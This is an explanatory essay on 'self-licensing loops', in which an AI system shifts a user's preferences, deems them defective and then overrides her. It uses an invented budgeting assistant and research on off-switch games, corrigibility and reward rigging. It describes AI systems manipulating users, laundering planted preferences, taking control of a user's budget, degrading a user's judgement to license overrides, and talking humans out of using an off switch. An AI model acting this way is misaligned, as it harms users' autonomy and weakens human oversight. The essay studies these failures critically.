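# When an AI system causes the preferences it then overrides

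## What is a self-licensing loop?

A self-licensing loop occurs when an AI system influences what a user wants, judges the resulting wants defective, and uses that judgement to justify overriding the user. The concept draws on the philosophy of paternalism and on research into how AI systems change their users' preferences. It is unrelated to "self-licensing" in psychology, which *Licensing effect* (2018) describes as people allowing themselves something bad after doing something good.

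Maya, an invented user, tells her budgeting assistant in January that she wants to visit her sister every year. The assistant's company scores it on how fast its users' savings grow, and for ten months the assistant describes travel as waste whenever it comes up. In November Maya cancels the trip. The assistant also follows a welfare rule that discounts preferences people form by adjusting to narrowed options (philosophers call these adaptive preferences). Maya's new indifference to travel fits the rule, so the assistant declares her judgement about spending unreliable and takes over her budget.

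The loop has three links. The first is influence, here the ten months of talk about waste. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, includes a category for this sort of influence, in which the AI offers confident evaluations and the user adopts them uncritically. The second is the defect judgement, a finding that a preference should not carry its normal authority because of how the person came by it or what it is for. The third is the override, in which the system acts against the person's current stated preference in the name of that person's own good or "real" wishes.

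All three can be present without making a loop. They form one only if they pass a dependence test, meaning that the ground for the override would not exist if the system had acted otherwise. Suppose the assistant had listed the airfare without comment, and Maya had still wanted her trip in November. Then she would have no adapted preference, the welfare rule would have nothing to apply to, and the assistant would have no case for taking over, so the ground depends on what the assistant did. Now suppose that Maya had a gambling problem before January and the assistant takes over her budget because of that. This may be wrong, but it is not a loop, because the assistant's remarks about travel influenced her without contributing to the ground for the override.

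Counterfactual tests like this one can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same result. If Maya's brother-in-law was also calling travel a waste every Sunday, she might have cancelled even without the assistant's remarks. Under a strict reading of the test, there would then be no loop, even if those remarks were what actually changed her mind. The test is therefore more reliable when it indicates a loop than when it doesn't.

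### Preferences, shifts and baselines

Philosophers usually treat a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). In January Maya prefers the trip to the extra savings, and in November she prefers the savings. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a much broader definition, which includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Under the comparative definition, the influence on Maya doesn't change her preference until her ranking flips, whereas under the broader one, a twinge of guilt at an airline advert in June already counts as a change.

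A preference shift is any change in what a person wants or values, whatever its cause. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists adaptation to what is available, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice as causes. A shift alone doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. If Maya had found out in June that fares had doubled, and cancelled for that reason, she would have learned something, and few people would object to an assistant that told her. Franklin and colleagues accordingly distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation.

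To say that the assistant shifted Maya's preferences, one also has to say compared with what. That comparison point is the baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set it at the way the person's preferences would have evolved in the system's absence. They imagine a policy of doing nothing, and say that a system influences the person if the likely course of her preferences under the system differs from the likely course under that policy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the same thought into a quantity:

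$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the state of the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is what the system does, $\pi_0$ is the baseline conduct, and $d$ is a measure of distance between the two expected states. The proposal is to cap both the shift at any one time and the total shift over the whole period, but it does not specify $\pi_0$. The baseline might be minimal intervention, but for a teaching system the fair comparison might be a human tutor.

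The choice of baseline changes the size of the shift in Maya's case. Suppose she wants one trip a year in January, her rent goes up in June, and without any assistant she would have settled for a trip every second year. With the assistant, she wants none. The shift is one trip a year compared with January, but half a trip a year compared with what she would have wanted without the assistant. A prudent human adviser might have talked her down to a trip every three years, and compared with that, the shift is only a third of a trip a year.

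The January figure is the easiest to get but the worst guide, because using it attributes the effect of Maya's rent to the assistant. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, so the initial state is a poor yardstick for harm. The dependence test calls for a baseline in which the assistant behaved differently and everything else in Maya's year stayed the same, but nobody can observe that year. The 2024 paper concedes that a "do nothing" policy is hard to pin down in practice, and Kanwal and Tran add that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when the person's path already contains a harm such as addiction.

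### Two kinds of override

Overriding people for their own good is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. The takeover of Maya's budget meets the conditions on autonomy and consent (assuming she never agreed to it). It less clearly meets the condition on motive, because an assistant that earns its score from savings growth may not be acting only for her good, if it can be said to have motives at all. The entry's opening definition is looser and covers interference "defended or motivated" by a claim that the person will be better off. The takeover fits this definition because it is defended as good for Maya's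 welfare, whatever its motive.

The same entry distinguishes hard from soft paternalism. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop people from doing what they knowingly and freely choose, while a soft paternalist steps in only to find out whether the choice is voluntary and informed. The standard example is John Stuart Mill's: if a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, we may hold him back to learn whether he knows about the damage, but if he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. People who care about autonomy tend to find soft paternalism acceptable, and the assistant's argument seems plausible because it resembles soft paternalism. The assistant claims that Maya's November choice was never fully her own. Somebody who would reject "we know better than Maya how she should spend her money" might well accept "this isn't really Maya's view". But soft paternalism would only justify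 pausing to talk with Maya, not running her budget from then on.

After its defect judgement, the assistant could rebook the trip. That would be a restoring override, which returns to what the person wanted before the influence. In the story, it instead runs the budget on its own view of sensible spending. That is a substituting override, which follows the system's own estimate of what the person should or would want.

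In Maya's case, only the substituting override adds to the system's power. If the assistant rebooks the trip, it carries out a decision Maya made in January, before any of the talk about waste. It gains no control over the destination or her other spending, and its savings score goes down. If it takes over the budget, it controls all her spending, including the trip, the restaurant in December and the new coat in February, although the defect concerned only the trip. Its estimate of what is good for Maya would then come from a system tuned to make savings grow.

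Restoring overrides can still do harm. Rebooking goes against what Maya says in November, and she may have reasons of her own by then. The result about power also doesn't hold in every case. If Maya had wanted in January for the assistant to manage all her money, restoring that preference would hand over just as much control. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help bring their actions into line with their higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Rebooking the trip falls between the two, because the goal is Maya's but she never authorised anyone to enforce it.

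Developers can write rules against substitution. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes a rule that the model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice on matters that are legitimately theirs to decide. But a system can accept this rule in full and still take over Maya's budget if it holds that what happened in November doesn't count as her choice.

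### Two simpler faults

The loop is easily confused with simpler kinds of misbehaviour, such as ordinary paternalism, in which an assistant overrides a user it has never influenced. Suppose Maya installs the assistant in November, having already given up travel after years with a controlling partner, and it applies the welfare rule and takes over on the first day. People can dispute whether the rule is good and whether it fits her case, but the assistant did nothing to produce the evidence.

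Or an assistant may obey a preference that it planted. For example, it talks Maya out of travelling, then moves her travel fund into savings when she asks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives end up inside the user's preferences and the system then appears to be serving the user's wishes. The assistant overrides nobody, so a check that looks only for disobedience will find nothing. Kanwal and Tran make the general point that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, that standard does not distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that gets compliance by shaping them.

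The natural cure for preference laundering is to stop taking shaped preferences at face value, which requires a defect judgement. A developer who adds a rule that discounts planted preferences therefore supplies the step that preference laundering lacks to become a self-licensing loop. Philosophers also use "laundering" for the cure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, it means filtering out some of a person's preferences before using the rest to judge her welfare. The entry warns that if other people do the filtering, "problems of paternalism will be difficult to avoid". In a self-licensing loop, the system that plants the preference also does the filtering.

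A self-licensing loop can arise without anyone planning it. One team at Maya's company may have picked savings growth as the score because users like to see savings grow, while another may have written the welfare rule with controlling partners in mind. The loop appears when both run in the same product. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training, and has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Maya's assistant has an incentive to disparage travel. Whether it has intent is hard to establish, but intent isn't part of the three links or the dependence test. The loop doesn't strictly require an incentive either, since Carroll and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised system could, with very low probability, behave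 in a maximally manipulative way. Nor does the influence have to be hidden, and Maya can be fully aware that her assistant disparages air travel. Intent may still matter when people assign blame, although the same paper holds designers responsible for the safety of their systems regardless.

### Why no simple rule of obedience settles it

An example from the 2024 paper shows why defect judgements can't be replaced by a rule that the assistant always obeys the present user, or always obeys the earlier one. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

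Under the rule "always obey the present wish", the assistant places Alice's fast food order. There is a decent argument for this, since the present Alice has to live with the answer. But Carroll and colleagues add that the assistant was trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and learned during training that soothing her worries about her health worked better than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothed her, and she became content with her fast food. The Alice who made the original request would have been horrified. Under the rule, this counts as a success, so the rule permits preference laundering.

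The rule "always obey the earlier wish" requires the assistant to refuse. That protects Alice against the soothing, but it also binds her if she has recovered, or has thought it over and decided she was too strict with herself. Two more cases from the same paper show this drawback more clearly. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose makers fitted it to the preferences he had at the start, when he endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant serves that ambition by pushing him into a poet's life, and when he finds that he dislikes it, the assistant keeps him there because it is what he originally wanted.

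Both rules ignore how the wish changed. Alice's two requests could come word for word from a woman whose doctor has given her the all-clear or from one whose assistant has talked her out of her worries, and most people would want the assistant to treat the two women differently. More elaborate formulas don't obviously do better. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too averse to risk to be practical. In many settings, the risk-averse methods ruled out everything except doing nothing.

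So some judgement about how a preference arose seems hard to avoid, and the assistant is the obvious candidate to make it because it was there the whole time. But if the assistant did the soothing, it can now describe the contented Alice as unreliable and start planning her meals, which is Maya's situation again. Alice's case does differ in that her first request was a pre-commitment, an instruction given in advance about how to treat her later, conflicting wishes, while Maya only said that she wanted to see her sister.

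## How can a system built to help end up in the loop?

Maya's assistant has an incentive to disparage travel because its score goes up when she saves. Carroll and colleagues give a smaller example in which we can calculate such an incentive exactly. At each step, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but exposure turns him into a believer. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once he is a believer, each later one at +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he goes back to disliking conspiracy theories.

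Suppose the developers train this system to maximise real-time reward, which is the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at that moment. If doing nothing counts as zero, exposing him at every one of $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Three steps earn 100, and ten steps earn 800. At any horizon above two steps, the best policy is to expose Bob every time. Better data about Bob wouldn't help, because the example already assumes the system knows how he would rate everything in either state.

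The problem comes from adding up the ratings of two Bobs as if they came from one person. The original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, so the sum favours whichever Bob is around for longer, and the system controls which one that is.

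Carroll and colleagues argue that the arithmetic shows Bob is better off only if satisfaction adds up over time and the ratings of different selves are comparable, and that both assumptions are contested. They also give an example with the same structure but a different story, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired user into exercising, and once she is energised she values the nudges. Here the influence can seem desirable, although the trainer and the conspiracy feed are mathematically the same.

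The incentive doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers either. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about settings in which a person has two possible states and the system can move them permanently from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the move is higher than the best long-run average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the move, provided it plans far enough ahead. The reward lost by changing someone is lost only once, while the gain comes at every later step, so enough steps will make up for even a very large loss. Planning over fewer steps can remove this incentive, but it can also create others.

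Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement come close to maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings to a different objective, which judges the whole interaction by the person's final preferences. That is worse for Bob, because all the ratings then come from the believer he has become, so the system can gain reward by influencing him even in a single step. These comparisons rest on idealised descriptions of training and concern what the objective rewards, which a given system may not have learned to exploit.

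A system can also shift preferences by narrowing someone's options. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of Overcooked, a game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person enjoys some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions gets more enjoyment out of each soup. If she starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises her real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. Each onion she carries moves her taste half the remaining distance towards onions, so after three she is seven-eighths of the way there. The welfare rule in Maya's assistant discounts adaptive preferences like this one, so a robot that followed the rule would have a reason to discount the taste it had just produced.

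A system can end up in the loop without being built to persuade. Kanwal and Tran describe preference change as a possible by-product of optimisation, as when a recommender tuned for immediate enjoyment serves more and more short, highly stimulating content. The ability to help is also hard to separate from the ability to influence. As *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out, a model that understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could work out which arguments and framings will persuade that user. An assistant that knows Maya worries about money can advise her better, but it can also work out that calling travel "waste" will affect her.

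### When does a helpful system leave the decision to the user?

The override needs a separate explanation, because a system could shift someone's preferences and still do whatever she asks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of when a helpful system should defer. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$. The human knows $U$ but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

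The off-switch game fits any situation in which a system could hand a decision to a person, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. In Maya's case, taking over the budget counts as acting at once, and asking her first counts as waiting.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is

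$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the expected value of the robot's best choice without asking, which is to act if the action looks good on average and switch off otherwise. When $\Delta$ is positive, the robot should defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. $\Delta$ is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is highly confident in its plan. A robot that is completely certain of $U$ gains nothing from a rational human's answer, and it should act alone if it expects her to make any mistakes.

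The paper then lets the human make mistakes. It assumes that she allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

so she errs less often when more is at stake. At $\beta = 0$ she is perfectly rational, and as $\beta$ grows, her choice approaches a coin flip. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait becomes

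$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human reverses what the robot would have done by itself. The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly her choice responds to the value of the action. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices are informative. The second is what her reversals would cost if they came at random, like lightning. As $\beta$ rises, her choices become less informative, and a robot that leans clearly one way may do better without asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

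*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the question to a series of orders. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does what it infers she would prefer, based on all her orders so far. The best possible robot is completely obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys her and achieves more for her by doing so. The more irrational she is, the larger its long-run advantage over an obedient robot, but the longer that advantage takes to build up, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

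That analysis assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the things the human cares about, the robots obeyed less than they should have and could serve her worse than robots that always obeyed.

Maya's trip can illustrate why. Her reason for going is her sister, but suppose the assistant's model of her preferences includes only money. She can stay at home, take a cheap flight or fly first class. If she likes keeping money, staying at home is best. If she likes getting rid of it, flying first class is best. The cheap flight can't be the best option unless she is indifferent to money, so when she orders it, her order looks like a mistake.

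Irrelevant extra features did far less harm in the simulations. They made robots more obedient than necessary, but the robots still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often it would have followed each order based on what it inferred from that order alone. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features without worsening the others' later performance. This test treats disagreement as evidence against the model, not against the user as a defect judgement does.

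### What a wrong estimate costs

The trade-off is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The user knows which it is but makes the wrong call with probability $e$. If the system acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it defers, she gets the +10 when the action is good and she approves it, and the −10 when it is bad and she approves it by mistake:

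$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

| User's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better of the two | Acting minus deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Deferring is better until $e$ reaches 0.4, which is also how often the system would be wrong if it always acted. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, the system should defer as long as the user is wrong less often than the system's own best guess.

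Suppose the system wrongly estimates the chance of a good outcome at 0.9. It then calculates that acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10$e$, so it stops deferring once $e$ exceeds 0.1. If the user errs one time in five ($e$ = 0.2), the system acts because it values acting at 8 and deferring at 7. The user actually gets 2 on average, when she would have got 4 by deciding for herself.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs similar scenarios, in which errors in a system's model of reward remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. A mistaken defect judgement has the same effect because it inflates the system's estimate of the user's error rate, $e$. If the true rate is 0.1 but a welfare rule sets the estimate at 0.5, the system acts and the user loses 3.

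Developers can't solve this by making every system as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They found that extra uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait, but that uncertainty beyond the correct level makes the robot less useful.

Users can also err in one direction more than the other. Wängberg and colleagues show that this kind of calculation works for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, given the chance that the action is good, the average gain and loss, and how reliable the user is in each case. If the user in the example errs only by approving bad actions, deferring is worth 6 − 4$e$, which never falls below the 2 from acting. If she errs only by refusing good ones, deferring is worth 6 − 6$e$, and acting is worth more once $e$ passes two-thirds. The case for overriding her therefore depends on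 refusals that the system regards as mistaken. If an assistant has talked its user into approving everything, it has no refusals to override, and the problem is preference laundering instead.

### Does a helpful system gain from a confused user?

A system that truly maximises the user's good gains nothing by damaging her judgement, and can lose a good deal. Milli and colleagues found that a robot's advantage over obedience grows as its user gets worse at deciding, which may seem to give the robot a motive to make her worse. But in the table, acting gains on deferring only because deferring becomes less valuable. The most the system can achieve for the user falls from 5 at $e$ = 0.1 to 2 at $e$ = 0.4, and stays there as $e$ rises further.

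Withholding information is a less clear case. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that shares the user's goals sometimes has a reason to withhold information. In one case, a person makes more mistakes with complete information than with part of it, so the assistant suppresses some to make her decision easier. This fits the calculation above, since the assistant is lowering $e$.

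*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which the user ignores what she could infer from the system's decision to consult her. In some of these games, giving her better information makes the expected outcome worse, so a system that shares her goals could prefer her to know less. A better-informed user is therefore not always better for a helpful system, but this doesn't give the system a general reason to make her judgement worse.

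Garber and colleagues also show that a well-aligned system may act without asking the user, even if she is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, they can average at most 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75, partly because she can now infer from being asked that the code is new.

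An override alone therefore doesn't prove that the system has a bad goal. But the advantage in the file example comes from knowledge the assistant can't fully share. Garber and colleagues prove that if the system can communicate everything it has observed to a rational user, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. If Maya's assistant knows something about her finances that she doesn't, that is mostly a reason to tell her.

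A system can enter the loop most directly by pursuing a proxy, something that only roughly tracks the user's good. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result depends on an AI that already tries to optimise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. Suppose the system in the worked example instead scores 1 whenever the action goes ahead, good or bad. Following the game theory, its developers let it act without asking only if the user's error rate is above 0.4. With a user at $e$ = 0.1, the action goes ahead with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. If the system can push her error rate above 0.4, it is allowed to act every time. Its expected score then rises from 0.58 to 1, while her expected value falls from 5 to 2. The threshold is right for a system with the right goal, but it gives this system an incentive to make its user incompetent.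 Maya's assistant, with its savings score and its welfare rule, has the same incentive.

Overconfidence leads to the loop less directly, by removing the loss that would otherwise discourage a system from damaging its user's judgement. The system that puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9 estimates that it can achieve 8 for the user whether $e$ is 0.1 or 0.6, so by its estimate nothing is lost as she gets worse at deciding. It has no positive reason to confuse her, but any small benefit from doing so would be enough to make it choose to.

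A system may also influence the user for an unrelated reason. Soothing Alice's worries about her health might be kind, but if it makes her a worse judge of her own diet, her error rate goes up. At $e$ = 0.5, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 1, so an accurate calculation of what is good for her now favours the override. The formula for $\Delta$ takes the human's reliability as given, regardless of who reduced it.

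A working off switch doesn't close this gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which builds on Garber and colleagues' game, counts a switch as functional if the system ends up off when it waits and the human then says "off". A switch can meet that definition even if the system has talked the human out of ever using it.

### Choosing whose answer counts

What counts as an error is clear in the off-switch calculations because they treat $U$ as fixed, but it becomes unclear when preferences change. Maya's refusal to travel in November is a mistake by her January preferences but not by her November ones, so her error rate depends on which preferences are used as the standard. The system can't settle this simply by observing what she does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists, among the principles behind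 games of this type, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, so a system that changes Maya's behaviour also changes its evidence about what she prefers.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as its goal. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Becoming a banker is easier, so it yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. A child that maximises its reward therefore asks the mother. By choosing which parent to ask, the child chooses its own reward while appearing to learn what to aim for.

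Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if both parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals the right career.

Some processes are influenceable but not riggable. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it wants its opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent now only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier.

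An agent that can rig its goal will even give up points to do so. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that leads to a score of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a score of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by either standard, scoring 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

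The paper also tested this with agents trained on a small grid, where they could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (for the banker) or to a stethoscope (for the doctor). Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to walk straight to the money without asking either of them. Until it asked, its learning process treated both careers as equally likely to be right, which gave that walk a nominal value of 4.9. Under the goal both parents would have given it, the walk was worth −0.1, and going straight to the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9. An agent whose goal depended on what the mother would say under a fixed default policy walked to the stethoscope.

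A system that is free to decide which version of a user counts has the same freedom as the child choosing which parent to ask. Maya wanted the trip in January but wanted to save by November, so an assistant scored on savings does better by listening to the November Maya. In the story, it accepts her November view on the trip, which saves money, and then cites her change of mind as a reason to ignore her on everything else. From then on it resembles the agent that asks neither parent, because it acts on its own estimate and avoids an answer that would lower its score.

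Maya's assistant can do more than the child, who can only choose between answers its parents would have given anyway. The assistant spent ten months shaping what November Maya would say. Armstrong and colleagues expect this power to be hard to remove, because a learning process that humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that keeps learning from its user's corrections has such a process.

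## How does a system decide that a preference is defective?

Before an assistant can discount a user's preference, it needs a way to tell defective preferences from sound ones. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in connection with poverty and the oppression of women, and their tests give conflicting results in Maya's case.

### How the preference formed

Jon Elster's classic test starts from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. Elster wanted to distinguish the fox's change from learning and other ordinary changes of mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains, he proposed that an adaptive preference forms unconsciously, when the discomfort of holding on to a wish leads someone to turn away from it. The test concerns only how the preference formed, as LibreTexts' *The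 capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the grapes would be good for the fox.

Maya's case is harder than the fox's because she could still afford the trip and flights were still available. If the assistant's remarks made her feel that she couldn't afford to travel, her options narrowed in her own eyes, and she may have stopped wanting the trip to spare herself the frustration, which would be sour grapes. But if the remarks persuaded her that the trip was poor value, she changed her mind because of an argument, and Elster's test doesn't detect bad arguments. The assistant's welfare rule about narrowed options fits Maya only if she felt that travel was closed to her, and the assistant would have to know a good deal about her state of mind to be sure of that.

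Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that writers on the subject treat several different psychological changes as one. Maya may still want the trip but have come to believe that spending money on it is wrong. Her preference hasn't changed, and a mistaken belief calls for evidence rather than control of her budget. Or she may have fallen into a habit of dwelling on the queues and the cost whenever she thinks of travelling, which hides her continuing wish to go. Breakey notes that this habit fades quickly once the object becomes available. If her sister sent a free ticket and Maya started packing, that would show she had wanted the visit all along, since she would leave the ticket unused if she had truly become indifferent.

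In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) proposes that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation, and that only satisfying authentic preferences makes our lives go well. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes his standard as whether a preference formed "necessarily unconsciously". This is narrower than Elster's standard because it covers only influences that would stop working if we noticed them, not every influence that happens to escape our notice.

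Maya knows that her assistant disparages travel, because it does so openly, but she may not know that the company scores it on her savings. If she would have dismissed the remarks had she known about the score, they worked only because she was unaware of it, and her November preference looks covert. It doesn't look covert if she would have agreed with the remarks anyway.

Even a clear finding that covert influence shaped a preference may not show that the preference is defective. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, an earlier article by Colburn, held that preferences formed through covert influences are defective, but *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) replies that its argument doesn't establish that anything is wrong with them. An example shows why someone might doubt Colburn's claim. A man might come to love a piece of music because a café played it quietly every morning while he was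 falling in love with his wife. The cause is hidden from him, and it might not have had this effect if he had been paying attention, but few people would call his love of the music defective.

Enoch narrows the class of defective preferences differently, arguing that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has helped cause them. Under this test, the assistant would have to find that somebody treated Maya unjustly. The most obvious suspects are the assistant's company and whoever chose the savings score, and an injustice by them would be an odd reason to give their product more control over her.

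### What the preference is for

Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. The widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness. Yet *What are Adaptive Preferences?* reports that only 2.5% of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that allocated healthcare by complaints would have sent it to the men. Sen concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing, and that we should look at their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished.

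By this standard, ten months of talk about waste took little from Maya, since in November she could still visit her sister if she chose to. Taking over her budget removes that ability. LibreTexts raises a complication about people who have a capability but don't believe it is open to them. An observer who respects their choices will mistake a false belief for a free decision. Maya is in this position if she wrongly thinks she can't afford the fare, and the assistant could correct her belief by showing her the balance of her account.

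We can use Sen's approach to decide where to look, but we need more to decide which preferences to discount. Martha Nussbaum provides a criterion by listing central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments, and discounting preferences for going without them. How a preference formed is secondary. Nussbaum thinks it is often good, for example, when someone unconsciously adapts by giving up a childhood dream of becoming the world's greatest opera singer. She also counts preferences for having the capabilities on her list even when those preferences are habitual.

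Whether Maya's preference passes depends on how it is described. If it is described as a preference for less tourism, it gives up nothing on the list, but if it is described as a preference for seeing less of her sister, it may affect her emotional attachments. The assistant's records show a cancelled flight, which fits both descriptions.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* raises the worry that Nussbaum's method is circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to help decide what goes on her list of central capabilities, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it. The paper proposes asking instead whether someone has *had* a central capability, even if she doesn't value it. A woman's rejection of paid work counts for little if she never had the chance to do any, and for much more if she did. Maya has presumably visited her sister before and knows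 what she is giving up, so her preference stands under this test.

Serene Khader's test depends on both the content of a preference and its origin. In her definition, which LibreTexts quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that didn't support such flourishing, and we think she wouldn't have formed it under conditions that did. Maya's preference may well meet the third condition, but it probably fails the first two, since people can flourish without an annual flight and a nagging budget app is hardly deprivation. The result might change if her sister were the only person she was close to.

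Khader also lists mistakes that outsiders tend to make, and the assistant could make all of them. If Maya's rent had gone up, it could mistake a practical obstacle for a psychological one. If she was saving for a course, it could miss the trade-off. It could also fail to recognise a way of living well that is unfamiliar to whoever wrote its rules, such as a family staying close through long Sunday phone calls. Khader's remedy is to talk with the people concerned, find out how the suspect preference affects their lives, and look for a way forward with them.

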